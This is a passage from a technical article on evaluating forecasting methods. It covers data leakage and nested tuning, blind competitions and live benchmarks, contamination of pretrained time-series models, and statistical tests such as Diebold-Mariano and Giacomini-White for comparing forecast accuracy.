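When a global model trains on several series, the training data from one can contain information about another's test period. Suppose an analyst trains on the first 80% of each series, and one shop's data run from 2016 to 2020 while another's run from 2018 to 2022. The model then trains on the second shop's sales through 2021 and forecasts the first shop's sales for 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic affected both. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this can easily happen in collections such as those of the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, whose series do not line up in time.

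*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. They withheld the metro series and trained a model only on the other series, such as bus and train ridership. When the training data stopped at the start of the metro test period, the MAE for the metro was 439. When the training data extended to the end of that period, the MAE was 248, 43% lower. This gap is close to the worst case, because almost all the training series were strongly correlated with the metro.

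Meyer and colleagues then tested a leak that affected only a small part of the training data. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and forecast the US S&P 500 index, which was not in the training data. In one version of the training data, the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to May 2020, a period that includes the pandemic crash, the MAE was about 217 without the overlap and 190 with it, and the version with the overlap did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the year the two were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. The seven indices made up less than 1% of the training observations, so even a small share of overlapping data can matter when one event moves many series.

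The remedy is to set each origin at one calendar date and cut every series in the collection there. The same cutoff has to apply to versions of a series recorded at other frequencies, because a monthly total for June reveals the average of the daily values in June. A pretrained model may already have been trained on data from after the origin, and cutting the evaluation series does not remove that information.

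### Choosing settings inside each window

Most methods have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the number of lags, the strength of a penalty or the training window itself. Choosing the settings with the best score over all the test origins leaks the outcomes, even if every individual fit uses only past data. Nested tuning avoids this by making the choice separately at each origin:

1. Take the training window, say 365 days, and set aside its last 60 days for validation.
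2. Fit each candidate setting to the first 305 days, and score its forecasts for the 60 days.
3. Refit the best setting to all 365 days and forecast beyond the origin.
4. Record only the error of that last forecast, move the origin and repeat.

The chosen setting may change from one origin to the next, so the score measures how well the whole procedure forecasts in practice, including when it chooses a bad setting.

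Nested tuning takes more computation. With 724 origins and 50 settings, steps 1 and 2 need 36,200 fits. Choosing new settings only every 28 days and reusing them in between cuts this to 1,300, not counting the 724 final fits. The choice of predictors is also a setting. *bioLeak* notes that selecting genes on the full dataset before cross-validation can greatly inflate the apparent accuracy of even a simple classifier. Stopping a neural network's training where its test error is lowest also inflates its apparent accuracy.

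The cost of ignoring this is easy to estimate. Suppose $N$ settings are equally good, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of $\varsigma$. Li notes that the best measured score will exceed the true one by up to about

$$\varsigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

With $\varsigma = 0.02$ and $N = 50$, this is 0.056. It is an upper bound on the average excess. For independent, normally distributed errors, the average itself is somewhat smaller:

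| Settings tried | Average excess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.074 |

If all 50 settings have a true skill score of 0.10, the best of them will appear to have a score of about 0.145. It would usually beat a method with no settings and a true skill of 0.12, so the analyst would usually pick the worse method. Settings that make similar forecasts have correlated scores, which reduces the excess. Cutting the number of settings from 50 to 10 removes only about a third of the excess. Testing on four times as many independent outcomes halves $\varsigma$ and therefore the excess.

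Analysts can cause the same leak by hand. An analyst who studies the errors at the scored origins, adds a variable for school holidays and reruns the evaluation has tuned the method on the test outcomes. Li advises setting aside a final stretch of the series and not using it to make any choices.

### Checking for leaks

The most useful check is to change the later data and see whether earlier forecasts change. The analyst picks an origin, replaces every later value in every series and predictor with something absurd, such as ten times the original, and reruns the whole program with the same random seed. Every forecast made at or before that origin should stay the same. If the last value of the ten-value series is raised from 17 to 170, whole-series scaling turns the 13 at origin 4 into 0.02 instead of 0.43, so forecasts from any method that depends on the scale will change. The check also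 catches centred averages, whole-series decomposition, unfinished targets and, if the program includes the tuning, tuning on later origins. Repeating it at several origins helps because some errors appear only near the start or end of the data.

A second test is to run the evaluation on simulated random walks instead of the original series. A method that clearly beats the naive forecast across many of these walks is using future information. This test takes longer, but it also measures how much a leak lowers each method's measured error.

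Some checks can run as part of every evaluation. At each origin, the program can stop if the training set contains a target dated after the origin. In a large collection, a search for near-identical series can find the same data under two names.

None of these checks can detect a revised figure or a wrong publication date. The table lists such a figure under a date before the origin, so altering the later rows doesn't change it. The analyst has to find out when each figure first became public and whether anyone has revised it since.

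## Testing on outcomes no method has seen

Even if its code leaks no future data, a rolling evaluation uses events that the analyst already knows about. An evaluation is blind only if no step of building, tuning or training a method had access to the outcomes it is scored on. An analyst who compares methods in 2026 on shop sales from 2018 to 2023 knows that sales collapsed in 2020, and will probably include a method that adapts quickly to sudden drops. Few forecasters would have thought to do that in 2019. Each fit uses only data up to its origin, but the analyst chose the methods after seeing the whole series.

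Reusing public datasets adds to the problem. Even if every team tunes only on the training part of a popular dataset, teams publish and imitate the designs that happen to suit its test period, so together they tune on the test outcomes. *It's TIME* notes that gains on popular benchmarks have been slowing, which makes it harder to tell real progress from noise and quirks of the data.

### Competitions that withhold the outcomes

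Forecasting competitions can be blind because the organisers keep the outcomes secret until everyone has submitted. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) counts the M competition of 1982 as the first to accept forecasts from participants. In its successor M4, participants forecast 100,000 series, each from a single origin. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), all six pure machine learning entries did worse than a combination of three simple methods. Their developers could not adjust them after seeing the outcomes, which makes the result more credible than a similar result from replaying past data.

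The M5 competition covered 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products up to company totals (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). Participants could see their scores on one 28-day period while they worked, and the organisers used the next 28 days for the final ranking. The *Kaggle M5 accuracy final blog* (2020) reports that many participants improved their visible scores by multiplying their forecasts by a constant. A multiplier above 1 did best on the visible period, but one below 1 would have done best on the final period, so participants who chose a multiplier by its visible score made their final forecasts worse.

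A single origin keeps the outcomes secret, but the result depends on one stretch of time. Chris Fry of Google made this criticism, according to the notes *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020). Forecasters at Google test on a full year to cover all the holidays.

Outcomes are harder to withhold in a rolling test than in a test with a single origin. Suppose the organisers want 12 origins 28 days apart, with forecasts for the following 28 days. The history that participants need at the second origin contains the outcomes of the first, so publishing all the histories at once would reveal every outcome except those of the last 28 days. The organisers can avoid this by collecting the participants' programs and running them on hidden data, or by collecting forecasts one round at a time and releasing the outcomes after each deadline. If they collect forecasts in rounds, moving the origin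 one day at a time over the same period would take more than 300 rounds.

The M6 competition scored forecasts against outcomes that did not exist when the forecasts were submitted. Participants forecast 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, according to the University of Nicosia's *M6 competition* page. After a trial month, they submitted forecasts at 12 origins, one every four weeks from early 2022. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that participants found it very hard to forecast which assets would do better than others, or to beat the market consistently. No method could have seen the outcomes in advance, but it took a year to produce 12 origins. *Submitting Forecasts*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes a faster version for weather models, in which teams submit real-time forecasts every week.

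A competition dataset is unseen only until its outcomes are published. The M4 and M5 outcomes are now public, and researchers have used them in many of the studies described in earlier sections. Testing a method designed today on M4 is therefore another replay of known outcomes.

### What is already in a pretrained model's weights

Pretraining can expose a forecasting model to information about the outcomes more directly. Suppose a model trained in 2024 on thousands of series through 2023 forecasts sales from an origin in March 2020. The rolling window ends in March 2020, but it limits only the values the model receives as input. The training data still includes the pandemic values of many other series.

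Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage, as opposed to feature leakage, in which the inputs contain future information. The usual checks find only feature leakage. Changing every value after the origin doesn't change the forecast, because the leaked information is in the model's weights. Pretraining the model again at each origin, using only earlier data, would fully solve the problem but would take far too much compute.

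Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct contamination, where the training data includes the test series itself, from indirect contamination, where it includes only a related series covering the same dates. The experiments on Madrid transport and the S&P 500, described in the previous section, are examples of indirect contamination.

Direct contamination is hard to avoid because models and benchmarks draw on the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing dataset names does not reliably reveal such overlaps. Elecdemand is a subset of the same Australian data with its values divided by 1,000, and one set of electricity loads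 appears under three names in different collections.

A low error can also come from an easy dataset, such as a smooth seasonal series, so it doesn't prove contamination. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead train the model a little further on the suspect dataset and record how quickly its error falls and how far its weights move. A fast fall with little movement suggests that the model had already learned the data. Easy datasets also produce a fast fall, so the researchers compare the model with similar ones that never trained on the dataset. Across six models and 187 datasets, this method detected contamination better than ten methods adapted from research on language models. Its calibration relies on developers' published lists of training data, and it does not measure how much contamination improved a model's score.

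### How much contamination helps

Early evidence suggested that contamination could have a large effect. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, trained a version of the Moirai model without any of their test datasets and compared it with the original, whose training data included some of them. In Meyer and colleagues' summary, the original's average percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The gap was 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one. These averages are rough, because six pairs of scores in the summary appear under two different datasets, apparently by mistake. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

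Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect more carefully, using daily rainfall at US weather stations. The Chronos training data include one group of rain gauges from a national network but not others. They took 299 stretches of 576 days from gauges in the training data, which they checked value by value against the training files, and 300 from gauges outside it. All the stretches date from 2010 to 2014. The models received the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the remaining 64.

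Data recorded after the models' release, which the models cannot have seen, was easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to training. The difference was about twice as large as the gap the researchers wanted to measure, so comparing the contaminated gauges with this newer data would have been simpler but misleading.

About 73% of the days were dry, so the models' median forecast was nearly always zero. Each larger model had exactly the same MASE as the smallest one on at least 97% of the stretches. The researchers therefore used a different error measure, the models' training loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the values that occurred.

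If contamination helped the four Chronos models, their loss should have been lower on the gauges in their training data. It was 3% to 4% higher in all four, which range from 20 million to 709 million parameters, because the rain at those gauges was harder to forecast. Five models from three other families, whose published training data include none of these gauges, also had higher losses on them.

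The researchers then calculated the largest advantage from contamination that the data could still be hiding, as a one-sided 97.5% confidence limit:

| Comparison | Largest plausible advantage |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 4.2–4.6% |
| Adjusted for the gauges' difficulty | 4.8–5.2% |
| Adjusted, with nearby gauges treated as one unit | 5.2–5.7% |
| Relative to the five other models | 5.8% |

For the 46-million-parameter model, an advantage at the adjusted limit of 4.8% would mean giving about 10% more probability to the values that occurred. The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. The limits are below 11.5% because the measured difference went in the opposite direction.

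These limits apply only to direct contamination. The gauges outside the training data were typically 39 km from one included in it, so they recorded many of the same storms. Both groups therefore shared any benefit from indirect contamination, and it cancelled out.

A second experiment helps to explain why the effect was so small. Yang and colleagues added rainfall stretches to a training set a known number of times and continued training six models on it. Some of the stretches were exact copies, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and some were blends with other series. The researchers then tested whether the models improved more on these stretches than on ones they had never seen. They tried between 10 and 320 exposures, and the table shows the smallest number that produced a detectable improvement.

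| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (two versions) | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos (46M and 709M) | 20 | none | none |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10* |
| Moirai (small) | none | none | none |

*Not detectable at any higher dose, so possibly chance.

The researchers scored two of the models after every pass through the data. Exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures for the larger Chronos model and 9 for the smaller TimesFM. In Chronos's original training, each day of the rainfall records appeared only about once, and a whole 576-day stretch almost never appeared exactly as tested. The published training schedule for TimesFM implies several passes over its data, so it was probably closer to its detection threshold. The thresholds in original training are probably higher than in this experiment, where the added stretches made up 19% of the training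 set and came at the end of training.

The result for Moirai may be consistent with the large gaps in the earlier comparison. Both studies found little effect in the small version, and Yang and colleagues did not test the large version, which had gained most, because they could not train it stably. The earlier comparison also involved whole datasets, and a model can learn the typical daily pattern of Seattle traffic from a dataset without memorising any particular week.

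The effect of contamination depends on the model, its size and the data. A 5% advantage from it would be enough to reverse many close comparisons. Analysts can rarely measure the effect for a particular model and dataset, so it is safer to test on outcomes the model cannot have learned.

### Testing after the training cutoff

The quickest solution is to use only outcomes dated after the model's training data ends. Liu and colleagues built TimesX for this purpose. It is the benchmark of real series and news mentioned earlier, and its 190 variables include Google search volumes, commodity prices and exchange rates. An automated pipeline can extend it as new data arrive, for about $0.70 per variable per quarter.

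A test of how much the training cutoff matters used 120 search-volume series. Two general language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, have training data that ends in June 2024. For two pretrained forecasting models, the published training data rules out contamination in either period, so their results can be used to check whether the later period was simply harder to forecast.

| Model | MASE before June 2024 | MASE after |
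|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' errors rose by 12% to 16%, while those of the forecasting models rose by less than 2%. Gemini had the lowest error before the cutoff, so a test on that period alone would have favored it, but TimesFM-2.5 did better after the cutoff.

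Meyer and colleagues add that the test period has to start after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. Including one newly trained model therefore shortens the test for all of them. The table shows how much test data is left six months after that cutoff. The models can use older data as input, so no observations have to be set aside for a first window.

| Series | New observations | Horizon | Origins | Non-overlapping forecasts |
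|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 182 | 30 | 153 | 6 |
| Weekly | 26 | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Monthly | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

This is enough to find a large difference between methods with daily data, but with monthly data it is hardly better than a fixed-origin test and does not cover a full year in any of the three cases.

Data from after a model's training cutoff can still influence which version is released. Developers can train on data up to June, then in the autumn choose between versions by their accuracy on data from July and August. Testing only on data from after the release date prevents this.

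### Registering forecasts before the outcomes exist

A stricter approach is to collect the forecasts before the outcomes happen. *TS-Arena* (2026) introduces a platform that does this in repeated rounds:

1. The platform opens a round for a set of series with the same horizon.
2. It gives every participant the same recent history, 1,000 values per series.
3. Participants upload their forecasts.
4. Registration closes before the next value of the series exists. For data recorded every 15 minutes, participants have 14 minutes.
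5. The platform scores the forecasts when the last outcome has arrived.

Such a test prevents both direct and indirect contamination. The platform also stores the data as they stood at each origin, so later corrections cannot enter the inputs when someone repeats the test.

However, a value in a series can be known before its date. *TS-Arena* includes German day-ahead electricity prices, which an auction sets the day before delivery. Registration for one-day price forecasts opens at 2 p.m. UTC, after the auction has normally set the next day's prices, so these forecasts are blind only if they start from the day after next.

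The platform produces results quickly because its 186 energy series get new values at least every hour and its forecast horizons are one and three days. It runs 14 rounds a day, or about 5,000 a year. A test of 12-month sales forecasts would take a year to produce its first score.

The first published results are a replay of 2025, in which each pretrained model joined on its release date. This is nearly as strict as registration, because a released model's weights cannot contain later outcomes. Models were rated with the Elo system from chess, in which a model gains points by beating others. Chronos-2 came first with 1289, TiRex had 1270, and the seasonal naive forecast had 922. The gap between the top two is well within the reported uncertainty, which may be understated. *TS-Arena* calculates the uncertainty by replaying the same rounds in a different order, which does not show how much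 the ratings would change with different rounds.

### Methods that join at different times

In a test that runs continuously, models join at different times, so their average errors do not all cover the same period. In the *TS-Arena* results, TiRex has a lower average MASE than Chronos-2 (0.682 against 0.732), although its rating is also lower. *TS-Arena* attributes this to TiRex making fewer large errors. But TiRex joined in May and Chronos-2 in October, so the two averages cover different periods and cannot show which model is more accurate. The ratings are more reliable here because each win or loss comes from a round that both models forecast.

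*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar platform with a wider range of data, covering 17 datasets from 11 domains, including river levels, bicycle hire and Wikipedia page views. It scores a model only on forecasts made after the model joined. To make scores comparable, it provides tables for one fixed day, week or month, and a ranking that compares each pair of models only on forecasts that both made. A new model still shares few forecasts with the others, so its rank is uncertain for some time.

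The first results cover about a month of 2026 and the ten datasets that arrived without interruption. Wen and colleagues report that the ranking differs sharply from those of three benchmarks built on past data, where Chronos-2 ranks first on all three. The table shows the average rank of some of the 12 methods, where 1 is best. The range score measures forecasts of the whole range of possible outcomes.

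| Method | Rank by RMSE | Rank by range score |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

The reversal appears only in the range scores. By RMSE, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are still the best two. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to models forecasting poorly when conditions change. A technical cause is also possible, since the platform treats a single-value forecast as if the model were certain of it, which greatly worsens the model's range score. It is odd that the model with the best point forecasts does worse than ARIMA on ranges. The ranking was also unstable. In four weekly snapshots using the same range score, the lead alternated between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, none of which led over the month. One month on ten datasets is too little to show that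 benchmarks on past data are misleading.

A forecaster can run a small blind test with little effort by saving each candidate's forecasts at every real origin, along with the date and model version. A shop that orders weekly collects 52 origins a year this way. Until enough have built up, a replay is still the best guide for methods that the forecaster fits from scratch at each origin. A pretrained model should be compared with the other candidates only on origins after its release.

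## Whether a difference in accuracy is more than chance

When two methods forecast the same targets, one almost always has the lower average error, even if they would be equally accurate over a longer period. In an example from Diebold, a survey of professional forecasters predicted US inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, while a forecast based on bond prices had 1.92. The survey's lower error may be due to chance, and so may drift's lead over the naive forecast in the ten-value series.

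### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test starts from the loss differential, the difference between two methods' losses on the same target:

$$d_t = L(e^{A}_{t+h|t}) - L(e^{B}_{t+h|t})$$

The loss $L$ can be the absolute error, the squared error or any other measure the user chooses. A positive differential means method A did worse on that target. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero.

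*Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991) proposed a test of whether a difference in forecast accuracy is more than chance. The final version of the paper appeared in 1995. The test allows asymmetric losses and forecast errors that are biased, non-normal or correlated.

For $n$ differentials with average $\bar d$, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}$$

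where $\hat\omega^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the differentials, which is their variance adjusted for autocorrelation. For one-step forecasts, analysts usually skip the adjustment and use the plain variance. If the methods are equally accurate and $n$ is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The table shows the differentials for the ten-value series, with absolute error as the loss.

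| Origin | Naive | Drift | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The average differential is 0.278 and the variance is 0.460, so $DM = 0.278/\sqrt{0.460/6} = 1.00$. With so few forecasts, the normal distribution is a poor guide. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small-sample correction in 1997, which shrinks the statistic:

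$$DM^{*} = DM\,\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

They also compare it with a $t$ distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. Here the corrected statistic is 0.92, and the $p$-value with 5 degrees of freedom is about 0.40. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur in about 40% of samples. With squared errors, the $p$-value is about 0.56. If the differentials kept the same average and variance, the analyst would need 27 origins for the absolute-error gap to be significant at the 5% level.

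The test assumes that the mean, variance and autocorrelation of the differentials stay constant over time. Each method's errors can change, as long as the changes cancel in the difference. If method A is better until 2019 and method B is better afterwards, the average differential can be close to zero, and the test will then find no significant difference, even though the change matters to the forecaster. Diebold recommends plotting the differentials over time, which would show the change.

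### Forecasts more than one step ahead

Because overlapping forecasts share shocks up to $h - 1$ origins apart, Diebold and Mariano estimate the long-run variance of their differentials as

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ origins apart. The adjustment can be large. Suppose two methods forecast 12 months ahead, and the errors of each have the autocorrelation of random-walk errors but are unrelated to the other's. The long-run variance of the squared-error differential is then about eight times the plain variance. An analyst who used the plain variance would find a significant difference between two equally good methods nearly half the time.

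This formula can give a negative estimate. Take four two-step forecasts with differentials of 3, −1, 3 and −1. The variance is 4 and the covariance between neighbours is −3, so the estimate is $4 - 6 = -2$, which has no real square root. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in simulations that the estimate is negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts six steps ahead, and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which means declaring a significant difference whenever the estimate is negative. Harvey and colleagues show that this produces many false positives, and recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone whose variance estimate is always positive.

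The version with $h - 1$ covariances and the 1997 correction is still common. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses it to compare machine learning with the Phillips curve, an economic model of inflation, on about 205 forecasts. With samples of that size, this version is reasonable at short horizons, but differentials often have more autocorrelation than the formula accounts for.

In *ForeComp*, an R package for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) show how much the choice of variance estimate can matter. For each of the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, they compare professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US economic growth with a no-change forecast. The table gives the results of six versions of the test, with critical values calculated from the formulas in their paper.

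| Variance estimate | Statistic | 5% critical value | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no autocorrelation | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Three covariances, declining weights | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Eight covariances, declining weights | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Coroneo and Iacone | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |
| Averages of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | no |

The statistic falls when the variance estimate includes covariances, so the differentials must have been positively autocorrelated. The last three versions also use higher critical values, which allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate. Shin and Schor advise trusting these three when the versions disagree. The last version is easy to do by hand, by splitting the differentials into five consecutive blocks and running an ordinary $t$-test on the block averages.

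### When one model contains the other

Many comparisons involve nested models, where the smaller model is the larger one with some parameters fixed. *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2012) gives a simple example in which the series is a constant $\mu$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The smaller model always forecasts zero, and the larger one forecasts the average of past observations.

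If $\mu = 0$, the models would make identical forecasts once the larger one's estimated constant reached its true value. Every differential would be zero and so would their variance, so the test statistic would be zero divided by zero. In a real sample the estimated constant is never exactly zero, so the statistic can be computed, but it no longer follows a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken show that its distribution depends on the number of extra predictors and the ratio of test data to training data, among other things, so an analyst needs special tables or simulated critical values.

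Estimation error also puts the larger model at a disadvantage. With a window of $W$ observations, its expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/W$, while that of the smaller model is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. Let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$:

| Window | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.010 | 1.040 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| 400 | 1.010 | 1.003 |

The larger model is correct at every window length, but it forecasts better only with more than 100 observations. A predictor can therefore have a real effect even when including it does not improve forecasts.

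The Clark–West test, which *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses alongside two others, addresses the question about real effects. It adds the squared difference between the two forecasts back to the differential, which offsets the larger model's estimation error. In the example with $W = 25$, the larger model's expected squared error is 0.03 higher, but the adjusted differential averages 0.02 in its favour. With enough forecasts, the test would favour a model that forecasts worse than always forecasting zero. This result may be useful for testing an economic theory, but not for choosing a forecasting method.

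### Comparing whole methods

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) compares forecasting methods instead of models. A method includes the model, the way of estimating it and the training window, so the same regression fitted to 60 and to 120 months counts as two methods. The hypothesis is about the errors the fitted method makes, including those caused by poor estimates.

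Giacomini and White's theory needs an estimation window of limited length. With an expanding window, the estimates settle down as data accumulate, the forecasts of nested models converge, and the variance of the loss differential again shrinks to zero. With a fixed-length rolling window, the estimates stay noisy however long the evaluation runs, so the differential keeps a positive variance and the statistic can follow a normal distribution even if the models are nested. The 2003 working version of *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* adds that a rolling window suits economic data because laws, technology and ways of measuring the economy change.

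They also test a stronger hypothesis, equal conditional predictive ability, under which nothing known at the forecast origin helps to predict which method will be more accurate next. Suppose a simple method is more accurate in calm weeks, a complex one is more accurate by the same amount in stormy weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common. The average differential is zero, but the hypothesis is false if storms can be predicted at the origin, because that prediction indicates which method will be more accurate.

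The review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes the conditional test as a regression of the differential on a constant and the differential's past values. The Diebold–Mariano test is the same regression with only the constant. If the conditional test finds a pattern, Giacomini and White propose using the regression to choose a method for the next date. *Electricity Market Predictability* misreads the conditional test as showing whether one model consistently outperforms another in different conditions. A significant result can mean that neither method is consistently better, as in the storm example.

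### The dispute over the conditional test

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the conditional hypothesis is practically never true. With squared errors and forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$, the differential is

$$(y - f_1)^2 - (y - f_2)^2 = (f_2 - f_1)(2y - f_1 - f_2)$$

The forecaster knows both forecasts at the origin, so if they differ, the expected differential is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. At origin 9 of the ten-value series, the naive forecast is 15 and the drift forecast is 15.67, so the expected value would have to be 15.33. It would also have to be at the midpoint at every other origin. Since the forecasts contain estimation errors from the training window, the expected value of the series would have to move with those errors.

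Zhu and Timmermann also prove that the hypothesis cannot be true with a fixed window if the best forecast depends on data from before the window, as it does in many standard models.

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, which shares its title with Giacomini and White's paper, McCracken (2020) constructs a case in which the hypothesis holds. One method always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last $R$ values. Each new value is half that average plus noise, so the expected outcome is always midway between the two forecasts. McCracken calls such examples "strange and very unlikely to ever exist in economic data". If the hypothesis held for the inflation forecasts of Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, and also for those of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to publish identical forecasts.

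Testing a hypothesis that is always false can still be useful if the test reliably detects large violations, but McCracken's simulations suggest that it often does not. With up to 175 forecasts, the detection rate was usually well below 25%. With 1,000 forecasts, it sometimes reached 80% but in other cases stayed near 10%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the conditions at the origin do not matter.

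The weaker hypothesis, that two methods are equally accurate on average, does not have this problem. In the nested example, it holds whenever $\mu^2 = \sigma^2/W$. Testing it after a rolling evaluation is harder than it looks, though, because successive windows share $W - 1$ observations and therefore most of their estimation error. McCracken (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that this can make the differentials autocorrelated up to $W - 1$ origins apart, even for one-step forecasts. The usual rule counts only $h - 1$ covariances, which is zero for one-step forecasts, so it misses all of this autocorrelation.

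Zhu and Timmermann measured the effect by simulating 100 one-step forecasts from each of two equally accurate methods, a rolling average and a constant zero. The noise had occasional large drops. The table shows how often each test wrongly found a difference in accuracy at the 5% level.

| Skew of the noise | Window | Original Giacomini–White | Diebold–Mariano, several lags | $t$-test on two blocks |
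|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Mild | 30 | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Strong | 3 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| Strong | 30 | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Very strong | 3 | 53% | 46% | 12% |

The original Giacomini–White statistic ignores autocorrelation because the conditional hypothesis it tests implies that there is none. The Diebold–Mariano version did better in McCracken's simulations with normally distributed noise, where its false-positive rates were 3% to 9% one step ahead and up to 20% at longer horizons. Block averages are the safest choice, but two blocks leave one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7, so the test would miss all but very large differences. Five or six long blocks are a better compromise.

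Fitting a model only once causes a more serious problem, because its estimation error is the same in every forecast and the correlation between differentials never fades. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample to claims by Giacomini and White and by Diebold, in which the statistic grows without limit although the methods are equally accurate. With enough forecasts, the test will find a difference. That difference is real for the two fitted models, but another training sample might have reversed it. Many machine-learning comparisons train each model once and test it on thousands of points. A tiny $p$-value in such a comparison is much stronger evidence about the trained models than about the methods that produced them.

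### Whether to compare models out-of-sample at all

The Diebold–Mariano test takes forecasts as given, whether they come from a survey, a market or a model that nobody can inspect. Economists have mostly used it to compare models they built themselves, by splitting old data and simulating forecasts. Diebold objects to most of this work, arguing that splitting the sample wastes data, since each model is fitted to only part of it and the test uses only the rest.

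The alternative is to fit each model to the full sample and correct its error for the number of parameters. For linear regressions, a common correction is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which in one form is

$$\text{AIC} = e^{2k/T} \times \text{MSE}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the fitted data, $k$ is the number of coefficients and $T$ is the number of observations. In the earlier example, an average of ten values had an expected squared error of 0.9 on those values and 1.1 on a new one. With $k = 1$ and $T = 10$ the correction factor is 1.22, and $0.9 \times 1.22 = 1.10$. The formula recovers the error on new data without setting any aside.

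Diebold accepts simulated forecasts only for learning when and why a model did well, for example in recessions, and only if the forecasts use unrevised data.

Hansen and Timmermann, in their 2015 reply *Comment*, defend out-of-sample tests as protection against spurious results from searching through many models. They argue that adding four useless predictors lowers the sum of squared errors on the fitting data by four times the noise variance on average, and raises it by the same amount on new data. Someone searching for a spurious success out-of-sample must therefore overcome an expected increase in error.

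They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and searched every regression with four predictors from a given pool. A search succeeded if any regression beat the true model by a margin that a single regression would reach 5% of the time in-sample. With a pool of 25 predictors, the in-sample search succeeded more than 70% of the time. The out-of-sample success rate did not reach 5% until the pool had 20 predictors, which makes 4,845 regressions.

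Hansen and Timmermann point out limits to this protection. It weakens if the analyst uses an adjustment such as Clark–West, because that removes the handicap on large models. Trying different split dates can also more than quadruple the 5% false-positive rate, much as trying many window lengths does.

Besides needing a parameter count, the full-sample approach has a drawback for forecasters. The AIC assumes that one set of parameters fits the whole sample, so it cannot show how a method copes with a change or how much accuracy it loses between refits. Diebold's advice is good if the candidates are a few linear regressions on a short, stable series, and the analyst can report both kinds of result.

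### More than two methods

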